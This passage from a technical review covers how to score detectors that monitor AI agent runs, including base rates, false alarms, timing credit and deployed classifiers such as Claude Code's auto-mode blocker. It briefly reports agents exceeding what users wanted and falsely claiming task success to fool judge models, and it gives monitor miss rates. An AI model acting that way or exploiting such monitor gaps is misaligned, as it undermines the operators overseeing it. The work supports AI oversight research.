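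*TrajAD*'s precision and recall probably can't be used in the formula for F, which requires both to describe the anomalous class. The paper leaves the definitions of its metrics to a supplement, but its macro-F1 column offers a check. If precision and recall described the anomalous class, the confusion table would follow from them, and macro-F1 would be 82.7 for *TrajAD* and 75.3 for the untrained Qwen3-4B. The reported values are 81.81 and 70.43, so the 17% false-alarm rate that the formula gives for *TrajAD* is probably unreliable.

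Averaging over both classes, as macro-F1 does, doesn't explain the precision and recall figures either. On a balanced set where every output is a verdict, macro-F1 can't exceed class-averaged recall, but Qwen3-4B has a macro-F1 of 70.43 and a recall of 68.97. Averaging over the 13 tasks, or counting unreadable outputs as errors, could produce figures like these. One shouldn't derive a false-alarm rate from them without knowing how they were calculated.

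The same uncertainty affects Liu and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models are conservative and tend to assume that an agent's actions are valid. They infer this from precision being higher than recall for every untrained model. The conclusion would follow if the figures described the anomalous class. If they are class averages, precision can exceed recall whether a model favors "normal" or "anomalous", so the gap wouldn't show a bias toward "normal".

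### Test sets with no normal runs

Some test sets contain only anomalous runs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses two such sets to test the detector of the same name, a small neural network that checks whether a plan fits its task and whether the network can reconstruct the sequence of steps. Its recall is 0.86 on 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 0.92 on 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of runs by groups of agents.

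Both sets contain only anomalous runs, so a program that always answers "anomaly" would have a recall of 1.00 on each. Any detector that flagged at least one run would have a precision of 1.00. Advani reports only recall for these sets, and argues that it is the critical measure because a missed anomaly does more harm than a false alarm. Even if that is true, an operator who strongly prefers false alarms to misses still needs to know how many false alarms to expect.

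Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek v3.2-exp, two language models that Advani tested for comparison, both have a recall of 1.00 on Who&When, so they look equally good. But on a mixed set of 1,000 good runs and 836 runs into which GPT-5 had inserted bad steps, Gemini's precision was 0.93 and DeepSeek's was 0.77. These figures imply false-alarm rates of roughly 6% and 23%. The rates are approximate because the published precisions are averages over two datasets.

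Trajectory Guard's false-alarm rate on the mixed set works out to about 5%. That rate may not hold for the systems behind RAS-Eval and Who&When, because the detector was trained on two other sources, and a detector that relies on reconstruction can flag unfamiliar runs even when they are sound. Advani also found that precision falls on runs of more than ten steps, because valid long sequences are hard for the network to reconstruct too. Testing whether the high recall on the outside sets reflects real detection would require normal runs from the same systems.

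In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and compared how often a judge, a language model that assesses runs, flagged the faulty version and the clean original. The difference between the two rates, called paired discrimination, is in effect recall minus false-alarm rate. For four types of fault, a 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. Those faults didn't change the reply, so the judge read the same text in both versions and couldn't have detected them. It flagged the clean originals equally often, so its paired discrimination was zero despite its apparent recall.

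Grouping the faults by whether they damaged the outcome didn't solve this. Recall was 84% for faults that damaged the outcome, only 39 points above the false-alarm rate on clean runs. For faults that left the outcome intact, recall was 45%, about 5 points above the false-alarm rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of the clean runs, but with only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

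Recall minus false-alarm rate is zero for any detector that ignores the run, whatever the base rate, so it avoids F1's baseline problem. On OpenClawBench, this difference is 0.74 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.47 for GPT-5.4.

### Do untrained models flag too much or too little?

The two papers by Liu and colleagues seem to disagree, since untrained models flag far too many runs in OpenClawBench but supposedly too few in TrajAD.

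Much of the disagreement may come from the base rate. GPT-5.4 flagged about 42% of the OpenClawBench runs, although only 14.8% of the runs were anomalous. If the *TrajAD* figures are taken at face value, as describing the anomalous class, the untrained Qwen3-4B flagged about 44% of the runs there, where half were anomalous. A model that flagged a little under half of the runs in both datasets would therefore flag far too many in OpenClawBench and slightly too few in *TrajAD*.

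This can't be the whole explanation, because untrained models flag very different shares of the same runs. Liu and colleagues gave several of these models the Gold-300 runs, once with short instructions and once with the full labelling guide added. The shares below follow from the published precision and recall, and don't depend on whose labels are right.

| Untrained model | Flagged, short instructions | Flagged, with the guide |
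| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 18% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 31% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 42% |
| OLMo 3 | 47% | 46% |
| Granite 4.1 | 9% | 5% |

The automatic labels mark 15% of these runs as anomalous, and the human labels mark 8.3%. Granite, with the guide, flags a smaller share than either. So not all untrained models over-flag, even on OpenClawBench. Granite's low share may be partly an artefact, though, because the scoring counts an unreadable answer as "normal". This rule can only lower the other models' shares, so it can't explain why they over-flag.

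The prompt strongly affected which runs GPT-5.4, MiniMax and Kimi flagged. Without the guide, they had to use their own idea of an anomaly, which was evidently broader than the guide's. Their flags were also more accurate with the guide, judged against the human labels. Gemma 3 and OLMo hardly changed, perhaps because they couldn't apply long instructions well. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) improves only the text of the judge's instructions, using runs with known outcomes, and leaves the judge model unchanged. But models can differ widely even with the same wording. Advani gave Gemini and DeepSeek the same prompt, which told them to answer "anomaly" if they detected any issue, and DeepSeek raised several times as many false alarms.

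How well a detector performs probably also depends on the kind of fault. A third of the anomalies in *TrajAD*'s dataset are redundant steps that leave the result unchanged, and Liu and colleagues show an example in which an untrained model missed a repeated cleaning action in a run that reached its goal. A model that relies mainly on signs of success will pass such runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found this weakness in judge models that had to distinguish real successes from false claims of success in simulated customer service. It measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. Five judges were tested with several prompts, and no combination scored above 0.65. The judges gave higher failure scores to agents that admitted failing than to those that falsely claimed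 success.

Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The AUROC of the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from 0.640 to 0.632. This is compatible with the large effect of the OpenClawBench guide, because the guide defines what counts as a fault, while a specification describes what the agent should have done. A prompt can also change how many runs a judge flags without making it better at telling faulty runs from sound ones.

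*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found models clearly flagging too few failures in data without planted errors or an even split between successes and failures. It tested models that read both text and images on about 1,300 runs of agents using websites and desktop computers. The agents failed in 53% of the web runs and 78% of the desktop runs. Some models caught only half of the failures, and often produced reasoning that explained away the agent's mistakes. Half of the runs would be far too many to flag in OpenClawBench, but too few in the desktop runs even if every flag were right.

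## How the rarity of anomalies changes the trade-off

About one run in seven in the OpenClawBench test set is anomalous. If an operator has more reliable agents, or wants alarms only for serious faults, the share may be one in a hundred or one in a thousand. As the share falls, a detector can keep the same recall and false-alarm rate, but its precision will drop.

### From 66% precision to 1%

Bayes' rule gives precision from the recall R, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate b. A randomly chosen run is both anomalous and flagged with probability Rb, and both normal and flagged with probability F(1 − b). Every flagged run is one or the other, so

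P = Rb / (Rb + F(1 − b))

The fine-tuned detector from OpenClawBench has a recall of 0.813 and a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. If both stay fixed, it produces the following alerts per 10,000 runs:

| Base rate | Anomalous runs | Hits | False alarms | Alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14.8% | 1,480 | 1,203 | 622 | 1,825 | 66% |
| 1% | 100 | 81 | 723 | 804 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 729 | 737 | 1.1% |

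From the first row to the last, the number of anomalies falls by 99%, but alerts fall by only 60%. A reviewer reads an average of 1.5 alerts for each anomaly found at the highest base rate and about 90 at the lowest.

The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

P / (1 − P) = (R / F) × b / (1 − b)

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a run is anomalous by R/F, or about 11. GPT-5.4 has the same recall but a false-alarm rate of 34.7%, so its alarms multiply the odds by only 2.3.

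The ratio also helps in judging whether a warning sign is worth an alarm. Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed command-line runs met visible error signals about equally often, so R/F for an alarm on any such signal would be close to 1. But before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed runs. Flagging runs in which the agent responded to none would catch about 63% of the failures and wrongly flag about 8% of the successes, giving an R/F of about 8. A live detector would probably do worse, because the point at which recovery became impossible is known only in hindsight.

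When anomalies are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than finding more anomalies does. At a 1% base rate, raising the OpenClawBench detector's recall to 100% would increase its precision from 10% to only 12%, while halving its false-alarm rate would increase precision to 18%. For half of its alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8% at a 1% base rate, or to 0.08% at a 0.1% base rate.

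### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge what a positive result means, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that looks for intrusions in computer logs. He imagined a small site with a million log entries and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion affects ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

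A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At that rate, with a more realistic recall of 0.7, 58% of its alarms would be right. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

One person could perhaps read 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep taking them seriously. He cited research suggesting that most operators of power stations and paper mills would lose faith in a warning device well before half of its alarms were false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection, so his 50% limit was an assumption.

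Rarity also makes a detector look better at identifying normal runs than it is. At a 1% base rate, 99.8% of the runs that the OpenClawBench detector does not flag are normal, but 99% of all runs are normal to begin with.

R and F may change in a new setting, although these calculations assume they stay the same. Recall depends on the mix of anomaly types, and the false-alarm rate depends on what the normal runs look like. Axelsson raised this problem about a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The final test included new attacks but, he suspected, the same kind of background traffic as in training, which would hide false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless activity. The confidence filter on the OpenClawBench test set could have a similar effect.

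Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as hits. For agents, this could bring quick improvements if many false alarms have the same cause, such as an agent answering from memory, because a developer might remove them all with one change to the prompt.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

A detector that outputs a score has a different recall and false-alarm rate at each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. A detector that flags runs at random lies on the diagonal between these points.

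Axelsson points out that choosing randomly between two operating points for each run can achieve any point on the straight line between them. He doesn't recommend this in practice, but it is a useful check on whether a detector adds anything. The detectors that Liu and colleagues compared output only verdicts, so each is a single point. Randomly flagging 30% of the runs that the fine-tuned detector passed would raise its false-alarm rate to GPT-5.4's level and its recall from 0.813 to 0.87. GPT-5.4's recall on this test set is lower than 0.87, so it does worse than the fine-tuned detector with random flags added.

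The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the recall averaged evenly over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. It is a poor guide when anomalies are rare, because an operator may be able to use only false-alarm rates below 1%, and that part of the curve can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall, and a detector that flags runs at random has an area of about the base rate, b. Unlike the ROC curve, the precision-recall curve changes with the base rate even if the detector ranks runs equally well. At a recall of 0.813, the fine-tuned OpenClawBench detector has a precision of 0.66 on the test set, but would have a precision of 0.10 at a 1% base rate. The area measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance in a deployment where anomalies are rare,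 unless one recalculates precision for the lower base rate. Even then, the average includes levels of recall that would produce more alerts than anyone could read.

### Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate

When reviewers are few, recall at a fixed, low false-alarm rate is a more useful measure. The evaluator sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of normal runs score above it, then reports the share of anomalous runs that score above it.

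The right false-alarm rate depends on the number of runs and how many false alarms reviewers can handle. If they can read 100 a day, the limit is about 1% for a system with 10,000 runs a day and about 0.125% for one with 80,000. Very low rates are hard to measure, though. The OpenClawBench test set has 2,255 normal runs, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean only about two false alarms.

The next table compares two hypothetical detectors. Each detector's ROC curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through the listed points to (1, 1). The F1 scores assume a 10% base rate.

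| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 30% | 55% |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 80% | 62% |
| Best F1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Detector A has a higher F1 and AUROC than detector B, but B finds nearly twice as many anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate. A reaches its best F1 at a 5% false-alarm rate, where it finds many more anomalies than B. B separates a smaller group of anomalies very cleanly from normal runs but has trouble with the rest.

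The ranking by F1 also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of runs are anomalous, the best F1 is 0.26 for A and 0.43 for B, because A's extra false alarms outweigh its extra hits. A benchmark with many anomalies can therefore lead to choosing the wrong detector for a deployment with few, even if both detectors behave as they did in the test.

### Three ways to value the trade-off

An operator still has to decide how many false alarms a caught anomaly is worth. One way is to put a cost on each kind of error. Let c_M be the cost of a miss and c_F the cost of a false alarm. If a run has probability p of being anomalous, passing it has an expected cost of p × c_M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_F. Flagging is cheaper when

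p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

Suppose a miss costs $200, net of the cost of reviewing the alert, and a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time. The operator should then flag any run with more than a 2.4% chance of being anomalous. Reviewing these alerts could be worthwhile even if most of them were false.

This rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities at the deployment's base rate. If they aren't, one can compare thresholds by counting errors. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra hit brings fewer than c_M/c_F extra false alarms (40 in this example). At a 1% base rate, moving detector A from a 1% to a 5% false-alarm rate adds 50 hits and 396 false alarms per 10,000 runs, or about 8 false alarms per hit, so the move is worthwhile. For B, the same move adds 7 hits and 396 false alarms, or about 57 per hit, so B should stay at a 1% false-alarm rate.

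Comparing costs can also help determine whether to use a detector at all. With the same prices and a 1% base rate, the OpenClawBench detector's errors cost about $7,400 per 10,000 runs, while missing every anomaly without a detector would cost $20,000. At a 0.1% base rate, the detector's errors cost about $4,000, while missing every anomaly would cost $2,000. The detector breaks even when about 1 run in 450 is anomalous.

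A second way is to limit the number of alerts per day. The operator sorts runs by score and reviewers read from the top until they run out of time, so nobody has to estimate a cost or a probability. But the limit is fixed, so if an update to the agent doubles the number of anomalies, reviewers still read the same number of runs and more anomalies go unread.

The third is to require a certain recall, such as 80%, and accept the false alarms that come with it. This makes sense when a missed anomaly could do irreversible damage, but catching the last few anomalies can add a very large number of false alarms. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) treats a miss as worse than a false rejection when an agent does security testing, and recommends one setup for users who care about cost and another that puts recall first for high stakes. Its 7.7% violation rate comes from tasks designed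 to tempt agents, so the rate may be lower in ordinary work.

These three approaches can favour different detectors. The figures below are for 10,000 runs with a 1% base rate.

| What the operator compares | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest total cost of errors | $6,475 | $9,495 |
| Anomalies found within 150 alerts | 32 | 54 |
| False alarms at 80% recall | 495 | 4,950 |

A is better if the operator can pay for as many reviews as the costs justify, or must catch 80% of anomalies. B is better if the team can read only 150 alerts. The better detector differs between the first and second rows because the $5 price assumes that another reviewer is always available. When reviewers are fully occupied, a false alarm also keeps them from reading another run, so they miss anything they would have found there.

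*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alert is too costly when attackers are rare, and that ignoring every alert makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

### What deployed detectors report

Reports from companies that run detectors on live agents usually leave out at least one of the numbers needed for these calculations. For example, Nanda and colleagues describe Meta's misbehaviour classifiers but give no recall or false-alarm rate. Meta required a precision of at least 80% because it planned to base fixes on the results. It chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, gave it examples from users' complaints, and ran it on 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 runs.

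One can still estimate the false-alarm rate from the 29.2% of runs that Meta's classifiers flagged. If exactly 80% of those flags were right, 5.8% of all runs were sound but flagged, and the false-alarm rate was at least 7.6%, close to the OpenClawBench detector's rate. The classifiers could meet an 80% precision bar with that false-alarm rate only because misbehaviour was common. With the same false-alarm rate and a 1% base rate, their precision would be at most 12%. The estimate is rough because Meta set the bar separately for each category of misbehaviour, so the precision of all the flags together may not be 80%.

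If the classifiers ran on all of Meta's traffic, they would flag about 23,000 runs a day. Meta avoids most of the review load by sending corrective advice to the agent instead of alerting a person, so a false alarm does little more than give the agent an unnecessary reminder. Meta tested the system by turning it on for half of its traffic for 15 days. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session than in the other half, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. These results include any harm from false alarms, so they measure the system's value better than precision alone does. They don't show whether a stricter or more lenient classifier would have done better.

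The base rate can also change while the detector stays the same. At Meta, the share of runs flagged for not following instructions was 18.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent's model and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, while the share flagged for infinite loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes a much larger change in an Amazon coding agent. The agent often wrote file searches in a format its search tool didn't support, and they failed silently. Adding one line to the tool's description cut the share of affected sessions from about 23% to under 0.3%. A detector for this fault with a recall of 0.813 and a false-alarm rate of 7.3% would have had a precision of 77% before the fix and at most about 3% after it. A simple program could probably detect this particular fault without false alarms, but precision can fall in the same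 way for faults that take judgement to detect.

The clearest figures for two operating points come from auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A classifier checks each tool call before it runs and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic explains in an engineering post that most actions clear the first of two stages, so the classifier reasons only about the rest. According to gu-log (2026), a site that summarised the post, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

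| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision if 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule from an assumed base rate. The second stage loses about one hit in nine and removes 95% of the false alarms. For rare events this is a very good trade-off unless a miss is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. But the miss rates are uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true share of dangerous actions that get through could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, although Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* takes the 17% to mean about one in six.

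Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also offers some evidence on Axelsson's question of how people react when real alarms are rare. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

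This fits Axelsson's expectation that people stop paying attention to a warning that is nearly always false. But the testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less about damage. Tiredness could also explain the decline during a session. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison because it makes the product. The result still suggests that a detector's recall is higher than the share of anomalies people will stop, because a reviewer can dismiss a correct alert.

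The same post gives no false-alarm rate for the current classifier, which Anthropic has revised since the March figures. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But false alarms alone could produce that percentage. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block if errors were independent.

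The post also suggests that precision can be low for serious faults. Anthropic used a model to regrade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. It found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The pipeline may also have been looking for other problems, so these percentages don't measure its overall precision. But a reviewer interested only in severe, unrequested harm would have had to read, on average, about 16 flagged sessions with manual approval, or 42 in auto mode, to find one case.

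## Scoring alarms raised while the run is in progress

Most of the detectors discussed so far classify a run once, after it has finished. A detector that checks the run after every step can raise a false alarm at each check. Timing also matters, because an alarm that would have prevented damage at step 5 may be useless at step 15.

### From 1% per check to 39% per run

Suppose each check of a normal run has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks would be 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 39% for 50 checks and 87% for 200.

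Checks aren't independent, because each one covers almost all the same text as the previous one. If a harmless remark triggers a false alarm at step 12, it will probably trigger another at step 13. Some normal runs also look more suspicious than others throughout. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer runs, and the per-run rate is usually lower than it would be if checks were independent. For example, if a tenth of normal runs have a 10% false-alarm rate per check and the rest have none, the average is still 1% per check, but at most 10% of normal runs can have a false alarm. In the extreme case, the same 1% of normal runs trigger an alarm at every check, and the per-run rate is also 1%.

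The most reliable way to find the per-run false-alarm rate is to replay complete normal runs through the detector and measure the fraction with at least one alarm. If the detector outputs a score, the evaluator can take the highest score in each normal run and choose a threshold that only 1% of these maxima exceed. An evaluator who knows only the false-alarm rate per check can set a limit on it by dividing the per-run target by the number of checks. For example, with 50 checks per run, a rate of 0.02% per check keeps the per-run rate at or below 1%, however the false alarms cluster. When they cluster heavily, this limit is stricter than necessary and the detector misses more anomalies.

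A detector that checks for several types of fault has more chances to raise a false alarm. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) defines five types of hallucination in the runs of industrial maintenance agents, and counts a run as flagged if a detector finds any of them at any step. A ten-step run therefore gives the detector 50 chances to raise a false alarm.

Checking less often gives the detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm but delays some alarms. With a check every five steps, a 50-step run has ten checks, and the probability of at least one false alarm, assuming independent checks, falls from 39% to under 10%. Alarms then come two steps later on average, even if the detector recognises the anomaly at the first opportunity.

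### How a random detector can get 80% credit

Frequent checks also give a detector more chances to be right by luck. Take a 50-step run whose onset is step 10, and a detector that ignores the run and fires with probability 0.15 at each step. Its score depends heavily on the rule for giving credit:

| The detector gets credit for | Chance of credit |
| --- | --- |
| Any alarm up to and including step 10 | 80% |
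| Any alarm from step 10 to the end | 99.9% |
| A first alarm at step 10, 11 or 12 | 8.9% |
| A first alarm at step 10 | 3.5% |

If a detector fires independently on each step with probability 0.15, the chance of at least one alarm in the first ten steps is 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%. The chance that the first alarm falls on step 10 is only 0.85^9 × 0.15, or 3.5%, because the detector has to stay silent for nine steps and then fire. The best firing rate for this, 0.1, raises the chance only to 3.9%.

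In 77% of runs, this detector fires before anything has gone wrong, so false alarms account for nearly all of the 80% credit it gets under the most lenient early-warning rule.

If an alarm halts the agent, the evaluator should count only the first alarm in each run. A recorded run continues past that alarm, so a detector that fires at steps 3 and 12 can appear to have caught an anomaly that began at step 10, even though in live use the agent would have stopped at step 3. If an alarm only sends the agent advice, as at Meta, the later alarm is still useful, but the evaluator should count the earlier one as a false alarm.

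One can also correct a score for luck. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the formula

Adjusted score = (V − V_random) / (V_max − V_random)

where V is the detector's score, V_random is the expected score of a random detector and V_max is the best possible score. Cohen's kappa has the same form. A detector with 90% credit in the example would have an adjusted score of about 0.5 under the 80% rule and 0.9 under the 3.5% rule. The correction is especially useful when a scoring rule accepts alarms near the anomaly as well as on it, because a wider margin raises a random detector's score too.

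### Point adjustment

Researchers who detect anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings from a water plant, have had a similar problem. These anomalies often last for many time points. Under a common scoring method called point adjustment, if a detector flags any point in an anomalous segment, every point in the segment counts as correctly flagged. The reasoning is that one alert is enough for an operator to act.

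Suppose 5% of time points are anomalous, in segments of 1,000 points, and a detector flags 0.5% of all points at random. It will flag at least one point in 99.3% of the segments. After point adjustment, its precision is 0.91, its recall is 0.99 and its F1 is 0.95. Without the adjustment, its F1 is 0.01.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect on five widely used datasets. It compared random scores with seven published methods, using the threshold that gave each the best result.

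| Dataset | Best published method, adjusted F1 | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Random scores, ordinary F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.190 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.227 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.080 |

Random scores beat every published method on four of the five datasets. The exception, SMD, has shorter anomalies, averaging 90 time points compared with hundreds or thousands in the others. Agent runs are usually shorter than that, but even a short fault can let random scores do well if the detector raises alarms often. The 99.9% in the earlier table comes from giving credit for any alarm in a 41-step anomaly.

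Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting a segment only if the detector has flagged more than K% of it. This separates real detection from luck much better. When they averaged F1 over all values of K on SWaT, a trained model scored 0.88 and random scores got 0.41. But the method is a poor fit for agents, because it gives a higher score to an alarm that stays on. An operator needs one timely alarm, and if that alarm halts the agent, there are no later steps to flag.

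A limit on delay is more useful here. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods, describes a version of point adjustment that requires an alarm within the first k points of the anomaly. With k = 10, the random detector in the example above would catch 4.9% of the segments instead of 99.3%. According to the survey, precision can still be unreasonably high, because one early hit makes every point in the segment count as correctly flagged. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) also describes counting each segment as a single event, so that one long anomaly can't outweigh several false alarms. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) gradually reduces the credit for later detections.

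Even a sound measure can reward luck if people report only their best attempt. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested newer measures on six benchmarks by counting how often a random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score. A single random attempt did so on at most 11% of series for any measure. The best of three attempts did so on at least a quarter of series under affiliation-F1, which depends on how close alarms are to anomalies. Measures based on the ROC curve took about ten attempts to reach that level, while those based on precision and recall hardly changed on most benchmarks. Someone who tries dozens of prompts for an agent detector and reports the best result on the test set could benefit from luck in the same way.

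### Giving more credit to earlier alarms

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, extended precision and recall to anomalies that last for a range of time. A short companion paper by Lee, Gottschlich and colleagues (2018), *Precision and Recall for Range-Based Anomaly Detection*, sets out the formulas. The recall for one anomaly is

α × existence + β × overlap, with α + β = 1

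The existence term is 1 if the detector flags any part of the anomaly and 0 otherwise. The overlap term is the share of the anomaly that the detector flags, and the evaluator can give earlier steps more weight. If separate alarms cover the same anomaly, the formula can reduce the overlap term, for example by dividing it by the number of alarms. Overall recall is the average over all anomalies.

Suppose an anomaly covers steps 10 to 14, and the steps have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that earlier steps count more. The weights total 15. An alarm covering steps 10 to 12 has an overlap of 12/15, or 0.8, and one covering steps 12 to 14 has an overlap of 6/15, or 0.4. If α and β are both 0.5, their recalls are 0.9 and 0.7. If α is 1, both alarms get full credit, and timing doesn't matter.

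Range-based precision averages over the detector's alarms instead and has no existence term. An alarm that covers steps 8 to 12 has a precision of 0.6 because three of its five steps are anomalous. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out that this kind of scoring assumes the detector predicts at least one anomaly. A good detector will predict none in most agent runs, so the evaluator has to pool alarms from many runs.

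These weights also penalize the same delay more heavily when the anomaly is shorter. An alarm that starts two steps late and then stays on loses 60% of the overlap credit for a five-step anomaly, but only 8% for a 50-step one. For an agent, a two-step delay could do the same damage in both cases.

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which Lavin and Ahmad published in 2015, scores timing with a curve. It places a window around each labelled anomaly and counts only the first alarm inside it. Before weighting, that alarm earns

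2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

where y goes from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end. An alarm earns 0.99 at the start, 0.85 halfway through and nothing at the end. False alarms and missed windows cost points, and users can change the weights to suit their application.

Because the window is centred on the labelled anomaly, alarms before the anomaly earn the most credit. This makes sense for a machine that shows signs of wear before it breaks down. In the invented address-change run, however, an alarm at step 2 would be a guess, since the agent does nothing wrong until step 4. Starting the window at the onset would be better for agents.

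### Detection delay and mean time to a false alarm

Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, measures false alarms and delay separately. The mean time to a false alarm is the average number of steps a detector takes to fire on normal data. Detection delay is the number of steps between the onset of an anomaly and the first alarm after it.

Average delay can be misleading when a detector misses some anomalies. A detector that catches only the obvious half may have an average delay of one step, while a better detector that also catches harder cases may average three. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting the share of all anomalies, including missed ones in the total, that are detected within, say, one, three and ten steps.

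How much a delay matters also depends on what the agent does next. In the address-change run, an alarm one step after the wrong guess still leaves time to stop the write, but an alarm two steps after it is too late. It also helps to measure the share of anomalous runs in which the alarm comes before the first harmful action.

The best-known procedure in this field is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up evidence of a change and fires when the total reaches a threshold h:

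S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t))), with S₀ = 0

Here x_t is the observation at step t, f₀(x_t) is its probability if the run is still normal, and f₁(x_t) is its probability if the anomaly has begun. Evidence of an anomaly raises the total, and evidence against it lowers the total, but never below zero. This limit keeps a long normal stretch from delaying a later alarm.

Suppose a program looks for a warning sign, such as an error or an unsupported guess, at each step. The sign appears in 20% of normal steps and 80% of anomalous ones. A step with the sign adds log 4 to the total and a step without it subtracts log 4. If we call log 4 one point, the rule is simply to add or subtract one point and never go below zero. The following trace has an onset at step 10 and a threshold of 3 points:

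| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning sign | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The alarm comes at step 14, so the delay is four steps. A detector that fired at the first warning sign would have raised a false alarm at step 3.

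In this example, one can calculate the effect of the threshold exactly. The delays below apply when the total is zero at the start of the anomaly and the anomaly lasts until the alarm.

| Threshold | Mean steps to a false alarm | Normal 50-step runs with a false alarm | Mean delay in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 30 | 82% | 1.8 |
| 3 points | 135 | 30% | 3.5 |
| 4 points | 560 | 8% | 5.1 |
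| 5 points | 2,265 | 2% | 6.8 |

Each extra point adds less than two steps of delay but makes false alarms at least four times rarer. For agents, the mean time to a false alarm needs converting to the share of runs that have one. With the table's mean of 135 steps, 30% of 50-step runs would have a false alarm, even though the mean is much longer than the run.

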